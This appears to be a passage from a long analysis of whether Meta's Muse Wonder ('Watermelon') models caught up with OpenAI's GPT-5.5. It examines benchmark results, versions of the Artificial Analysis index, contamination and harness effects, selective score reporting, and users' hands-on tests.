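Meta's October results barely overlap with OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported three programming tests in April, but not DeepSWE or SWE-Marathon. Meta's results also have no category for science questions, mathematics or visual puzzles, where OpenAI had reported results on GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. If Wang was thinking of those tests in July, the October results can't be used to check his claim. Their absence is not a sign that Watermelon did badly on them, since Meta was selling an agent and the best models had little left to gain on GPQA Diamond.

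Two less direct comparisons are possible. The first uses a table on the website AlphaNeural, which appears to give GPT-5.5 scores of 70 on DeepSWE and 12 on SWE-Marathon. The table is anonymous and would normally be weak evidence, but its GPT-5.5 column includes the 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and the 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that R&D World lists for the model.

Muse Wonder scored 79 on DeepSWE to GPT-5.5's 70, a gap that chance could explain. The table also doesn't show whether both models took the same version of the test with the same harness. Vellum reports that OpenAI published a score of 72.7% for Sol on DeepSWE 1.1, the version Meta used. This appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, so a score of around 70 for GPT-5.5 is believable.

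Muse Wonder Full's official score on SWE-Marathon is 41 points above the one listed for GPT-5.5. That gap is far too large for chance, which would explain a difference of about 17 points even if the test had only 50 tasks. A change of harness could explain more of it.

The second comparison uses OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on most published tests, so a model that competes with GPT-6 Astra on agent tasks is very likely to match GPT-5.5 on them. This reasoning works only for similar kinds of task, since a model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at visual puzzles. Taken together, the evidence suggests that Watermelon had probably caught up with GPT-5.5 on agent tasks and programming by October.

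### Why October's scores don't settle the July claim

Meta had 102 days between the town hall and the release to keep improving the model. The larger Watermelon's final lead over GPT-5.5, the more it could have improved in that time and still have been level in July. Assuming the nine-point lead on DeepSWE is real, Watermelon was at least level on 2 July only if it gained less than about 2.7 points a month afterwards. On SWE-Marathon, it could have gained 12 points a month and still have been level in July.

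Muse Spark's history suggests that gains of this size are possible. 박정환 links to an earlier article on the same forum. According to its headline, version 1.3 raised the score for finding information in a million-token text from 55.5 to 98.1. Meta had released version 1.2 only four weeks before. Few skills improve that fast, and this one may have been weak because Meta had not worked on it yet. Several of Watermelon's skills could have been weak in July for the same reason, especially if Meta had not finished reinforcement learning.

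Scores can also fall before a release, for example when a developer trains a model to give shorter answers or to refuse dangerous requests. This effect is usually smaller, so the July checkpoint was probably worse than the released model, by an unknown amount. October's results make it unlikely that Watermelon was very far behind in July, but they can't show whether it had matched GPT-5.5 or was still a few points short.

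### How a developer's choices can raise its scores

Developers have considerable freedom in how they test their own models, and they can use it to get better scores without reporting false numbers.

Meta promotes Muse Wonder for "Active Memory" and "Active Focus", and it tested memory on its own benchmark. The Stochastic Parrot gave four rival models a simple 24-question memory test, and all four answered every question correctly. A memory test has to be much harder than that to show differences between good models, and whoever writes the test chooses how to make it harder.

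Muse Wonder Full also had an advantage from its effort setting, which Meta's results list as "max", the highest available. Meta warns developers in its documentation that choosing "max" for the ordinary Muse Wonder does not give them Muse Wonder Full, so nobody can reproduce the best scores through the programming interface. Customers who pay by the token get the ordinary Muse Wonder, which beat all three rivals in only four rows.

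Harnesses can matter more than either. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with a neutral one. On SWE-Marathon, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude models ran in Claude Code, and 虎嗅网 argues that one can't credit the result entirely to the models. That is right, because the score measures the model and the tool together, but it doesn't make the test unfair. Programmers mostly use these models inside such tools, and a neutral harness may suit one model better than another.

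Contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's 200 tasks on its own, but its training data included the solutions to 30 of the tasks. It solves those 30 and 60% of the other 170, for a total of 132, or 66%. It would lose the extra six points on new tasks. Contamination can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions online and developers collect training text from across the internet.

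Training on tasks that merely resemble the test has a similar effect and is harder to detect. To address this, Meta's October announcement included a plot of Muse Spark 1.3's and Muse Wonder Full's scores on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training against their scores on other kinds. Meta reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict.

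For example, if Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50% on unfamiliar tasks when it scored 70% on targeted ones, and Muse Wonder Full scored 55% on the unfamiliar tasks at the same 70%, the new model's skills would carry over better. This kind of result is useful evidence that Meta did not simply train the new model harder for the tests. But Meta decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar. It also compared the model only with its predecessor, so the plot can't show whether Muse Wonder generalises as well as GPT-5.5.

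### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. Meta's reputation for this goes back to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 1,417 points on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 and ranked second. A note in small print on Meta's website mentioned that this version was tuned for conversation, but most people who saw the ranking never saw the note and assumed they could download the same model.

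Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this version was one of them. LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred. It then added the standard Maverick to the ranking.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Using a different version for each test can produce a set of scores that no single version can match. For example, if one version scores 80% on chat and 60% on programming, and another scores 60% and 80%, the published results would show 80% on both.

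*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. With that many attempts, a company can get a good score by luck alone. If 27 versions all have a true score of 1,300 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10, the highest measured score will average about 1,320. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points.

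They also objected to how unevenly Arena shared its data, which companies can use for training. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely available weights had received 29.7% between them. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena disputed much of this. It said that the paper contained factual errors, that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had long been public, and that any developer could submit more models. It also said it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use. It argued that the advantage from picking the best version was small and would fade as people cast new votes on the released model. It added that the 112% gain came from an automatically graded test, not from the Arena's voters.

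The point about new votes is sound, but it applies only if the company releases the version that won, which Meta had not done with Maverick. Some of the benefit of trying 27 versions is real, because the versions differ and picking the best one gives the company a better model. The researchers also had interests of their own, since several worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. Even so, LMArena's reply did not refute their main finding, that a reader who sees one score needs to know how many others the company left unpublished.

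The same doubt applies to Wang's July claim. A laboratory partway through a training run has dozens of checkpoints and can test each on dozens of benchmarks. If Meta's staff showed Wang the best result on each benchmark, he could have reported in good faith performance that no single checkpoint had reached.

### What Meta has disclosed since then

Meta has become more open about its methods since Llama 4, though not steadily. In April 2026 it published its rules for comparing Muse Spark with rival models. Its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 went further. The report has more than 110 pages, describes the method for each benchmark, and includes appendices on harnesses, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Marie found much of this information missing from the industry's announcements.

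The model card for Muse Wonder is 13 pages long. Fried reported on the day of the release that a fuller report would follow, so the card may be short only because Meta finished it first.

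## Independent tests and experience in use

Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 38 on the same version of its Intelligence Index. These scores are the most direct evidence that Watermelon overtook GPT-5.5, but they date from October, and Wang was talking about an unfinished model in July.

### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis runs all the tests in the index itself. Version 4.3.2, in use when Meta released Muse Wonder, combined ten tests. AA-Briefcase and the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience counted most, at 15% each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In AA-Briefcase, a model gets the files of an invented business project, such as Slack exports, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and must produce finished documents. In other tests, the model operates business software, works through a computer's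 command line, answers questions about long PDFs or solves physics problems. Humanity's Last Exam counted for 10%.

Most of these tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase has no answer key. Language models check each document against a list of requirements and compare pairs of documents to decide which is better analysed or presented. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player's rating depends on whom they beat. To fit the rating into the index, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. It fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000, which is worth 25%, or 3.75 of the 15 points. A model rated 1,500 would get 50%, or 7.5 points.

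GPT-5.5 is also one of the three models that check the documents against the requirements, along with one from Anthropic and one from Google. Artificial Analysis uses several graders because a model may favour work by models in its own family. Any such bias here would probably help GPT-5.5 and not Meta, which has no model among the graders.

Every model gets the same instructions, without worked examples, and may write as much as its developer allows. Artificial Analysis repeats some of the smaller tests three or five times and averages the results. These rules remove most of the choices a developer can use to make its own model look better.

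### Muse Wonder's lead over GPT-5.5

On 25 October, Artificial Analysis' page on Meta's models showed 52 for Muse Wonder at its "max" effort setting, and its page *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)* showed 38 for OpenAI's model. The GPT-5.5 page doesn't give the version of the index, but it was almost certainly 4.3.2 as well. The page lists version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, which the firm introduced with 4.3.2, and another page on the site was still using 4.3.2 two days later.

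Muse Wonder Full scored even higher, at 56, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. The table also lists the scores Chen gives for rival models and the scores of Meta's earlier models.

| Model | Index score, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 48 |
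| Muse Spark 1.2 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 34 |
| Muse Spark | 31 (estimate) |

A 14-point lead is too large to be due to chance. Suppose each part of the index were a test with 100 questions, on which a model that answers about half correctly has a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging the parts with their actual weights gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the whole index, and 2.2 for the difference between two models. Two equally good models could therefore differ by four or five points by chance. Several of the real tests have far more than 100 questions, so the actual margin of error is probably smaller. By this rough standard, Muse Wonder was level with GPT-6 Astra and clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

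Because the index is an average, a model can be weak in one area and still score well overall. If Muse Wonder were 20 points worse than GPT-5.5 at the physics problems, which count for a tenth of the index, it would lose only two points overall. The index also leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from it in September. If Wang had those tests in mind, the 14-point lead does not directly test his claim.

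Muse Wonder also cost Artificial Analysis more to run, at an average of $4.54 per task compared with $2.63 for GPT-5.5, although Meta charges less per token. Meta also had a cheaper model at GPT-5.5's level of performance, Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 40 at $0.97 per task.

### Why 52 in April was not 52 in October

The original Muse Spark also scored 52, in April, when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) declared "Meta is back!" Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in between, partly by replacing tests with harder ones, so the equal scores don't show that six months of work and ten times the compute achieved nothing.

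Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* also rescores the older Muse Spark at 31 on version 4.3.2, 21 points behind Muse Wonder. The firm marks the 31 as an estimate pending a full evaluation, so the gap could change by a few points.

| When | Version | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Wonder | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.0 | 52 | – | – | 60 |
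| Early August | 4.1 | 43 | 54 | – | 55 |
| Late October | 4.3.2 | 31 (estimate) | 40 | 52 | 38 |
| Early December | 5.0.2 | – | – | 44 | – |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had broken a three-way tie for first place and led by three points. OpenAI's previous model had scored 57, so GPT-5.5's April score was 60.

GPT-5.5's total fell between April and October because the tests changed, not because the model got worse. In September, for instance, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.5 scores about 82%, with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where OpenAI reports 37.3% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 does no better than Sol on the new test, that change alone lowered its total by at least 4.5 points.

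Muse Spark 1.3's scores are even easier to misread. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave the model 62 at maximum effort and announced that Meta had reached the frontier (*Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). By late October, its score was 48. A buyer who remembered the 62 and saw Muse Wonder's 52 could have thought Meta's new flagship was ten points worse than the model it replaced.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka copies these scores into an online gallery of model designs and, for this reason, keeps separate figures for each version (Raschka, 2026). When he updated the gallery on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models with a matching page had a total on the new version 5.0. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* page no longer showed an index score. Muse Wonder and GPT-5.5 therefore had published scores on the same version for only a couple of weeks.

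New tests could also favour new models, because developers have had more time to train for that kind of task. There is slight evidence of this. Muse Spark 1.2 was one point behind GPT-5.5 in August and two points ahead on the harder October version, but that three-point swing is far too small to explain Muse Wonder's lead.

### What the index suggests about July

On version 4.1, which was in use when Wang spoke, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Muse Spark, Meta's previous model, scored 43. If Watermelon matched GPT-5.5, it would have been a clear improvement on Muse Spark.

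A week later Meta made up most of that gap without Watermelon. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Muse Spark 1.1 at 51, four points behind GPT-5.5, and the gap is the same in the October version of the index. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) called Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5 "effectively tied". To match GPT-5.5 on 2 July, Watermelon needed to be only about four points better than Muse Spark 1.1, the update Meta was about to release for its smaller model. That was a small improvement to expect from ten times the compute, unless the checkpoint had missed most of its post-training.

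Meta's rate of improvement that summer, however, suggests that Watermelon was still behind GPT-5.5 at the time of the town hall. Between 9 July and 2 September, Muse Spark's score at the same effort setting rose from 34 to 45 on the October version, or about six points a month. If Watermelon improved as fast between the town hall and its release, it gained about 20 points and started from around 32, below GPT-5.5's 38.

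That estimate is probably too low. It would put Watermelon behind Muse Spark 1.1, and Wang is unlikely to have boasted about a model worse than the one he was about to release. Watermelon would more likely have scored between 34 and 52 in July, and most of that range is above GPT-5.5's score. Artificial Analysis published no score for the July checkpoint, so the index can't narrow the range further.

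Models with equal totals on the index can have different skills, so someone with obscure questions might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.5 in August, whatever the totals were. AA-Omniscience gives credit both for right answers and for admitting ignorance rather than inventing an answer. In April GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy the firm had ever recorded on the test, but it trailed the leading models at avoiding invented answers. Meta's updates improved mainly by declining to answer more often. Muse Spark 1.1's rate of invented answers fell by 35 points while its accuracy stayed about the same, and that drop was worth about 1.4 of the eight index points the model gained. With Muse Spark 1.2, the rate fell by another 10 points and accuracy slipped from 41% to 38%.

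### Programming and security tests

Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with the programming tool it runs in. In mid-July, two weeks after the town hall, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex at about 76 and Muse Spark 1.1 in Opencode at 69. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 80. Programming was thus still a weak point for the model Meta was selling, though the gap of about seven points between it and GPT-5.5 was not very large.

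By October the Watermelon models were competing with the leading ones. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports that Muse Wonder Full, running in Meta's tool Muse Code, matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code on this index and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5. The site also reports that Muse Wonder Full finished in the top three on six of ten Artificial Analysis tests.

The narrow win over Opus 5.5 was gone by 28 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon was second to Opus 5.5 on the coding index. The firm may have retested Opus 5.5 or revised the index in the meantime. Wang had already told a user on social media that the new models were not yet as good as Opus 5.5 at programming, and that his team was trying to fix several bugs.

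Wang's concession seems at odds with Meta's published table, in which a Wonder model beats Opus 5.5 by five points on the programming test DeepSWE. But chance could produce a gap of that size, so his judgement is probably more reliable. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 is two points ahead of Muse Wonder Full in both Meta's table and the outside figures.

*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a second testing company, Vals AI, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks. Security was one of the areas where Muse Spark had trailed GPT-5.5 most, so first place in October suggests that Watermelon had fixed this weakness, probably by a wide margin.

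Forlini gives no scores for Wonder or GPT-5.5, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Some rivals may have lost points on such a test by refusing tasks that looked like hacking, because a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have completed the task.

### Who could test Muse Wonder Full

Keverenge (2026) writes in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full at launch. Chen writes that people could also use it in the Muse assistant app, but Keverenge and 爱范儿 both say the app would move to Wonder later.

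This restriction makes Muse Wonder Full much harder to check. Testers normally use a model through its programming interface, where they pay for tokens and choose the harness. Without that access, they have to work inside Muse Code, with its built-in instructions and a monthly allowance. Their results therefore measure the model and Meta's tool together, and they may be unable to run GPT-5.5 under the same conditions.

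Artificial Analysis presumably got its score of 56 with Meta's help. Meta gave the firm early access to Muse Spark in April, and in September the firm tested the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 while it was available only to Meta's partners. This is not improper, and the firm ran the tests itself.

Neither the late October nor the early December version of the firm's page on Meta's models lists Muse Wonder Full. The ordinary Muse Wonder is therefore the better model to compare with GPT-5.5. Anyone could pay by the token to run the same questions through both, and Muse Wonder, the weaker of Meta's two models, was already 14 points ahead of GPT-5.5.

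### What users reported

爱范儿 reports in its headline that benchmark scores rival Opus 5.5 but word of mouth is decidedly mixed. 虎嗅网 is harsher, writing in its headline that Muse Wonder flopped in hands-on tests.

爱范儿 describes three users' experiments in the first day or so:

- Chetaslua had the model write code for an animation with characters from *Dragon Ball*, and praised how quickly it responded. The voices and music came from other companies' AI tools.
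- Max Blade asked Muse Wonder Full and Opus 5.5 to build a lawnmower simulator in which the player can drink beer and smoke a cigar. Opus 5.5 produced detailed grass, trees and light, while Muse Wonder Full's scenery and hands looked crude.
- Bhavy asked for a rocket scene and preferred the result from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. By his own count he spent $14.30 on Muse Wonder and about $6.90 on Kimi K3.

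Each of these is one person's verdict on one task, and none involves GPT-5.5. Muse Wonder lost both direct contests, but an equally good model would lose both a quarter of the time. Measuring a model's win rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly a hundred varied contests. People are also more likely to post spectacular or embarrassing results than adequate ones.

The lawnmower contest was also uneven in cost. Blade estimated that, at API prices, the Muse Wonder Full run cost $4.11 and the Opus 5.5 run cost $99.43, about 24 times as much. It would be surprising if the extra computing hadn't improved the result. Although cheaper, the Muse Wonder Full run still used up the allowance on Blade's $50 plan, and he had to upgrade to the $200 plan to finish. That complaint is perhaps more informative than the pictures, because it concerns what a subscriber gets for the money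 and doesn't depend on taste.

Wang responded to the criticism by saying that Meta hadn't trained the model specifically for 3D game demonstrations, and he asked people to try it on real programming work. His explanation was convenient for him, but it fits the other evidence. The coding tests that Meta published mostly measure how well a model repairs existing programs, and a model can be good at that but poor at inventing a pretty scene from a single sentence. The praise for the model's speed also has some support, since Artificial Analysis measured 162 tokens per second from Muse Wonder and 86 from GPT-5.5.

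Reviews of the Muse assistant app are easy to mistake for reviews of Watermelon, but the app came out in September, before Wonder. Android Authority found the app "surprisingly useful in practice", and Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur whom Forlini interviewed about its success, said of Meta that "they caught up way faster than I thought." Users' complaints that Muse had read their private messages without permission are also about the app. Meta disputed the complaints and suggested that some of these users had given permission in an earlier conversation and forgotten.

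### Muse Wonder's position by December

When Muse Wonder Full came out, it was level with the second-best model in Chen's list, but it soon faced stronger competition. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new version of the Intelligence Index before the end of October. By 16 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at its two highest effort settings, followed by Fable 5.2 at a lower setting and Gemini 4 Carbon.

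On 4 December Artificial Analysis listed Muse Wonder at 44 on version 5.0.2, at the "max" effort setting. The score fell from 52 because the firm had again changed its tests, removing four and adding harder ones. At "high", one setting down, Muse Wonder scored 41 and cost $4.56 per task, compared with $6.95 at "max".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6 Astra had been level with Muse Wonder within the margin of error in October, so the new model is probably ahead of Muse Wonder. How it compares with Muse Wonder Full is less clear, because Muse Wonder Full had been three points above GPT-6 Astra.

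Muse Wonder was still the highest-scoring Meta model on the firm's December list. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 at its maximum setting, eight points lower, but cost only 14 cents per task.
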